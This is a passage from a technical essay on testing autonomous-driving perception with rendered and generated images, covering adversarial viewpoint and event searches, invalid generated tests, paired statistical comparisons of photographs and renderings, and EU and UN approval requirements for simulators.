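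ViewFool searches for a whole region of misleading viewpoints to reduce such false failures. It maximises the average loss over the region plus a bonus for how widely the viewpoints spread. Dong and colleagues argue that a rendering error is unlikely to mislead the classifier from every nearby angle. With the bonus, the gap between the two kinds of image shrank from 14 to 4 points for ViT-B/16 when the camera shifted and rotated. But when the camera only shifted, the gap grew from 16 to 21 points for ResNet-50 and from 24 to 27 for ViT-B/16. A wrongly fitted shape can persist across neighbouring views, so a wider region doesn't always protect against it.

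The team also photographed eight real objects with a phone, fitted NeRFs to them, and then filmed each object from around the viewpoint the search had selected. ResNet-50 misclassified 81% to 100% of the video frames for seven objects and none for the eighth, an orange. In another demonstration, it classified a real traffic light as a canoe and a street sign as a cinema. Returning with a camera is the most direct way to confirm a failure, and it would work for a road sign or a parked car, but not for a pedestrian who crossed the road last month.

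*Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) criticises ViewFool for not finding diverse misleading viewpoints, and trains classifiers on a wider range of them. A test of a driving model would also need to limit the search to positions a car's camera can reach.

Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *STRESSDREAM*, search for events instead of viewpoints. Once the starting frames and the car's actions are fixed, a diffusion model's initial noise determines what happens. StressDream adjusts the noise until the video shows an event that a text prompt describes, such as a collision. A vision-language model answers yes or no to whether the event occurs, and the probabilities of the two answers give the score:

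score = log P(yes) − log P(no)

Optimising for this score alone can produce implausible video, so StressDream also keeps the noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise. For the driving model Vista, the noise vector has 921,600 values, so its Euclidean length should stay close to √921,600 = 960. Two more terms penalise correlated values and an uneven mix of fine and coarse patterns.

Seo and colleagues first tried this on a toy car whose steering randomly reversed, because they could calculate which actions might cause a crash. Without the extra terms, the search often reported crashes that couldn't happen, but with them it found most of the possible crashes and raised few false alarms.

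The main result is a rise in recall from 54% to 94%, which seems to come from tests with robot arms. Those tests used 100 recorded failures and no successes, so they don't show how often the search produces a false failure for a safe action. For driving, the researchers scored how well the videos matched the prompt and how good they looked.

StressDream calls a video "plausible" if the world model could have generated it, which doesn't guarantee that the event shown is physically possible. A version of Vista not trained on collisions couldn't produce them even with steering. If a search finds no failures, the reason may be a gap in the world model's training data. Seo and colleagues also warn that the search may stay within videos that were already flawed.

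The share of runs that end in failure is a poor measure of a search. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) adds density, which measures how closely the generated failures match the common real ones, and coverage, which measures how much of the range of real failures they include. A search that produced the same unlikely crash every time would have a failure rate of 100% but low coverage. Both added measures need a sample of real failures, which is hard to obtain for a camera-based detector.

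### When the test itself is invalid

A generated test can be unfair even when its images have no defects. *DynNPC* (2024) examines simulated crashes caused by another vehicle's unreasonable behaviour. Many of these false failures occur because the software plans the other vehicles' movements before the run. DynNPC plans them during the run and rejects many unreasonable manoeuvres, but some cut-ins still leave the tested car too little time to brake.

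Image generators add another source of invalid tests. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of changing the weather and surroundings in simulator images. The first edits the whole image according to a text instruction, the second repaints everything except the road, and the third repaints the surroundings and then refines the whole image. Between 52% and 99% of the images were valid, depending on the method. Repainting only the surroundings worked best, probably because it leaves the road unchanged.

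Software can reject invalid images automatically by using a segmentation network to mark the road in the original and generated images, then discarding the generated one if the two roads differ too much. Baresi and colleagues report a false-positive rate as low as 3%, which presumably refers to invalid images that passed the check. The check suits the lane-keeping systems that made up most of their tests, but it can't detect a missing pedestrian because it compares only the roads.

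Generated conditions exposed 600 failures in 108 simulations, 20 times as many as the simulator's own conditions did. A separate test in CARLA found 25 red-light violations and three collisions. An engineer who checked only the road in such a test would not know whether the driving system had ignored a red light or the generator had changed the light's colour.

A small share of invalid images can account for most of the failures. Suppose 900 of 1,000 images are valid and the detector fails on 5% of them, which gives 45 failures. If it also fails on 60% of the 100 invalid images, that adds 60 more, so 57% of all failures come from invalid images. A check that lets through only 3% of the invalid images would cut those 60 failures to about two, though it would also need to keep most of the valid images.

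*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) compares a system's results on rendered images of car interiors with its results on real ones. The researchers recreated a random sample of passing and failing tests in a real vehicle, with three participants and a doll in place of the baby. The results agreed in 89% of the 53 pairs. One cause of disagreement was a black seat belt that the system could overlook in the rendering because its colour resembled the surroundings.

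With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 95%, even if all the pairs are independent. The sample also includes both passing and failing tests. If about half the pairs were failing tests and all of the roughly six disagreements were among them, almost a quarter of the reported failures would have been false.

### One thousand pedestrians, seen twice

A paired test counts both false and overlooked failures. Suppose 1,000 pedestrians appear in photographs and in renderings of the same views, with these results:

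| | Found in rendering | Missed in rendering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in photograph | 800 | 100 | 900 |
| Missed in photograph | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

Recall falls only from 90% on the photographs to 85% on the renderings, but the detector's result changes for 150 pedestrians. The renderings reproduce just 50 of the 100 real misses, so a test in simulation alone would overlook the other 50. Of the 150 misses in the renderings, 100 are false alarms about the detector, which finds those people in the photographs.

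The detector's answers on the two kinds of image still agree for 850 of the 1,000 pedestrians, or 85%. This is close to the 89% in the car-interior study, yet two thirds of the simulated failures are false. When failures are rare, agreement is high mostly because the detector gets the many easy cases right in both kinds of image.

Misses in the renderings partly predict misses in the real images. If the two were unrelated, the detector would miss about 15 pedestrians (1,000 × 0.10 × 0.15) in both kinds of image, but the table has 50. Of the pedestrians it misses in the renderings, the detector also misses one in three in the real images, compared with one in ten overall. An engineer could therefore use simulation to decide which recordings to inspect first, but not to count real failures.

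The detector's scores help explain why each answer changed. With a threshold of 0.5, almost any small change in the image could flip the answer by lowering the score from 0.52 to 0.48, while a drop from 0.95 to 0.10 points to a serious defect.

McNemar's test checks whether the difference in recall could be due to chance. It uses only the 150 pedestrians whose result changed. If rendering had no effect on recall, about as many should change from found to missed (b) as from missed to found (c):

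χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (100 − 50)² / 150 ≈ 16.7

Chance alone would produce a χ² this large about once in 22,000 tests if all the pedestrians were independent. The test checks only for a difference in recall, so with 75 changes in each direction χ² would be zero, even though the detector's output would have changed for 150 people. A report should therefore give all four counts as well as the test result.

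### Why 1,000 cases may count as fewer than 100

Pedestrians in driving data usually appear in many frames. Suppose the 1,000 cases are really 50 people who each appear in 20 frames. Rendering defects tend to persist, so each extra frame of the same person adds little new evidence. A common correction is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here n is the number of cases, m is the number of frames per person, and ρ is the correlation between one person's results in different frames. For ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 cases carry about as much information as 95 independent ones. χ² shrinks by the same factor, from 16.7 to about 1.6. Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about one time in five, so the results are no longer strong evidence of a difference.

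Different people in the same scene aren't independent either, because they share the light, the cameras and the reconstruction. A safer test treats each scene as a unit. Software randomly swaps the labels "photograph" and "rendering" for all cases in a scene at once, recalculates the difference in recall, and repeats this thousands of times. The result is significant if few of the swapped datasets show a difference as large as the observed one. With this test, adding scenes makes a real difference much easier to detect than adding frames does.

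### A real camera in the second lane

The paired test needs a photograph from the same position as the rendering. For a rendered lane change, separating the effect of the unfamiliar viewpoint from that of rendering errors takes four scores, including one on real photographs from the second lane. The scores below are invented:

| | Original lane | Second lane | Loss from viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
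| Photographs | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Renderings | 32 | 24 | 8 |
| Loss from rendering | 8 | 12 | |

The detector loses 4 points from the viewpoint alone and 8 from rendering alone. Together these would lower the score from 40 to 28, but it falls to 24. The remaining 4 points are the interaction:

interaction = (36 − 24) − (40 − 32) = 4

In this example, rendering does more harm in the second lane than in the original one. Without the score of 36, an engineer would see only the fall from 32 to 24 and couldn't tell that half of it would occur even with a perfect renderer. The sideways-shift results from Lindström and colleagues don't include a score of this kind.

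The interaction is harder to measure than the other losses because it combines the errors of all four scores. If each score has an independent standard error of 1 point, the interaction has a standard error of 2, so its 95% interval runs from about 0 to 8. Using the same streets and objects for all four scores should reduce this uncertainty. The size of the interaction also depends on whether the losses are measured in points or percentages. With a 10% loss from the viewpoint and a 20% loss from rendering, the predicted score is 28.8 points instead of 28.

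Ni, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Para-Lane*, present photographs that could fill the missing cell. They drove the same vehicle down three parallel lanes in each of 25 scenes and aligned the recordings. They then fitted several renderers to some lanes and compared the renderings with photographs from others. These are the results for standard 3D Gaussian splatting (3DGS):

| Photographs used for fitting | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS |
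|---|---|---|
| Same lane as the test | 22.99 | 0.344 |
| Lanes on both sides | 18.74 | 0.424 |
| Two lanes on one side | 17.85 | 0.440 |
| Next lane only | 17.05 | 0.446 |
| Two lanes away only | 16.26 | 0.472 |

Every fit used 200 images, so the advantage of having lanes on both sides came from the lanes' positions, not from extra images. Ni and colleagues recommend recording a street several times if a simulation requires free movement across it.

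PSNR fell by 5.9 dB for the first lane change but by only 0.8 dB more for the second. Some of the first drop may come from differences between the recordings rather than from the change in viewpoint. Each lane was recorded on a separate drive, brightness and water stains on the road changed slightly between drives, and the alignment still had an average error of about 1.3 pixels. A second drive in the same lane would show how much these differences contribute.

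Ni and colleagues did not run a detector. They masked out cars and pedestrians, and the dataset doesn't yet include 3D boxes for all moving objects. But road signs and lane markings stay in place between drives, so researchers could already use these recordings to measure all four scores for a sign classifier or a mapping network.

Han and colleagues assembled a larger set of 90,810 frames from existing driving datasets. Averaged over nine rendering methods, LPIPS got worse by 25% when the camera was in another lane, by 62% when it pointed in another direction, and by 70% when position and direction both changed. Differences in lighting explain part of the low image quality. A method that models the lighting of each photograph reached a PSNR of 20.2 dB in other lanes, compared with 16.4 dB for standard 3DGS, but this was still below the 28.2 dB it reached near the recorded views.

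They also masked movable objects in their main tests. But part of their data comes from several vehicles that recorded the same area at the same time, and they plan to use it to evaluate moving objects. Two synchronised cars in neighbouring lanes could photograph the same pedestrian at the same moment, which would allow the four-score test for people as well as signs.

### Adding or removing one defect

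These tests can show that rendering causes a miss without showing which defect is responsible. To narrow it down, an engineer can combine parts of the photograph and the rendering using a mask M, which is 1 on the pedestrian and 0 elsewhere:

mixed image = M · photograph + (1 − M) · rendering

This puts the photographed person into the rendered street. Swapping the two images puts the rendered person into the photographed street. Suppose the detector finds the person in the full photograph but not in the full rendering:

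| Photographed person, rendered street | Rendered person, photographed street | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Found | Missed | Defects on the person |
| Missed | Found | Defects in the surroundings |
| Found | Found | Only the combination causes the miss |
| Missed | Missed | Either is enough, or the pasted edge is to blame |

Pasting can leave a visible edge that affects the detector. To check for this, the engineer can use the same mask to paste a person from the next photograph into the current one. If the detector often misses these people too, the pasting method needs improvement.

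Adding a single defect to a photograph shows how strong it has to be. For a floater with colour c and opacity α, the changed pixels are

new pixel = (1 − α) · old pixel + α · c

The engineer raises α step by step and records the pedestrian's score. The engineer can do the same with blur. Suppose the score is 0.90 without blur, 0.82 with 2 pixels of blur, 0.61 with 4 and 0.38 with 6. If the renderer blurs the pedestrian by about 3 pixels and the threshold is 0.5, blur alone probably doesn't explain the miss. Adding the same blur to empty pavement beside the pedestrian would show whether it matters where the blur falls.

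Adding defects in pairs is also useful, because a ghost and a slight blur might together cause a miss that neither causes alone. Some defects are better added to the 3D scene than to the image. If an engineer moves the Gaussians of one parked car by 20 cm, the resulting ghost changes with the viewpoint as a real reconstruction error would. Lindström and colleagues trained a network to imitate NeRF defects, but it adds a mixture of them, so it is less suitable for finding the effect of each one.

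### Results by distance and class

Totals can also hide where rendering matters. Here are the same 1,000 invented pedestrians, divided by distance:

| Distance | People | Found in photograph | Found in rendering | Found in both | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 m | 400 | 395 | 390 | 388 | 9 (2%) |
| 20–40 m | 400 | 365 | 350 | 332 | 51 (13%) |
| Over 40 m | 200 | 140 | 110 | 80 | 90 (45%) |

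In the renderings, the detector misses ten people who are less than 20 m away. Seven of those misses are false alarms, about the same proportion as at longer distances, even though the rendering seems to do almost no harm at close range. An engineer should therefore check close-range failures individually, even when overall agreement is good. They are few enough to inspect and the most urgent for a moving car.

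Lindström and colleagues plotted detection agreement for ranges from 10% to 100% of the official limit, which is 30 to 50 m depending on the class. Because each range starts at the car, good results for near objects dilute poor results for distant ones. Separate distance bands, as in the table, avoid this. They would be particularly useful for FCOS3D and PETR, whose agreement fell less with distance after training on NeRF or NeRF-like images.

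Pedestrians, cyclists and signs need separate results too, but testing more groups produces more chance findings. Ten classes in three distance bands give 30 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold one or two would appear significant even if rendering had no effect. Choosing the most important groups before the test limits this problem.

### Finding defects without a photograph

*Reference-Free Assessment of Physical Consistency in World Model-based Video Generation* (Oh and Yun, 2026) checks generated video for defects by testing whether its frames agree with each other. The software estimates the camera's movement and the distance of visible points, then predicts where each point should appear in the next frame. A large prediction error suggests that an object has changed shape. A second measure tracks the movement of pixels between frames. A weighted sum of the two measures gives each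 video an anomaly score, and a sudden jump in the prediction error can show when and where a defect appeared.

They tested the score on generated videos of a robot arm. For each of five tasks, they compared the ten least anomalous videos with ten random ones. The average success rate was 74.6% in the less anomalous videos and 66.2% in the random ones, compared with 79.0% for the real robot. These averages overstate the improvement because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Measured task by task, the average distance from the real success rate fell only from 20 to 18 percentage points. In the cup-stacking task, filtering increased the error: the real robot succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 63% in the random videos and 79% in the filtered ones.

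The method works poorly on defects that last throughout a clip. Oh and Yun tried it on a well-known clip from OpenAI's Sora with artifacts that people easily notice, but the score hardly changed between frames because the artifacts were always present. In badly corrupted frames, the software couldn't match any points and sometimes returned an error of zero, which normally means perfect consistency.

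Checking for consistency between frames has a serious limitation on reconstructed streets. A ghost car in a Gaussian scene has a fixed 3D position, so it moves correctly from frame to frame and passes the check. The method is better suited to world models, whose objects may flicker or change shape.

To check a reconstruction of a street, an engineer could make two versions, one from the odd-numbered photographs and one from the even-numbered ones, and render both from the new position. Regions where the two renderings differ are unreliable. The comparison could reveal holes and poorly placed surfaces, but not a defect that both versions share, such as the missing legs of a pedestrian modelled as a rigid object.

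### What approval rules require of a simulator

Manufacturers who use simulation as evidence for approval must show that it is credible. In the European Union, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. The version adopted in August 2022 includes a framework for assessing the credibility of virtual tests. The criteria are what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what expertise its users need, and whether it suits the intended purpose.

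The manufacturer must document the models and their input data, state their assumptions and limits, and estimate the uncertainty of the results. It must also compare simulated results with real tests and justify the measures and accuracy limits it uses. The regulation does not set a minimum PSNR or a maximum share of false failures, so a manufacturer could present a good average score as evidence, and the authority would have to judge whether it was relevant.

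The United Nations rules take a similar approach. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, and later amendments extended it to higher speeds and automated lane changes. Baresi and colleagues cite it as one of the standards that require extensive coverage of the conditions in which a system will drive. A manufacturer that uses simulation under this regulation has to show that the tool is valid for the scenario, including how well its results correlate with physical tests. UN working groups have also been preparing broader rules for automated driving. Because the EU and UN frameworks are both still changing, an application has to follow the text in force at the time.

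Neither framework prescribes the paired or four-score tests, but these tests would provide the kind of evidence both call for. A manufacturer might want to use rendered lane changes to show that its car detects pedestrians. Agreement on the recorded path would support only tests close to that path. For the lane change, the authority could reasonably ask for real photographs from the second lane, separate results for pedestrians at each distance, and the number of real misses that the simulation failed to reproduce.
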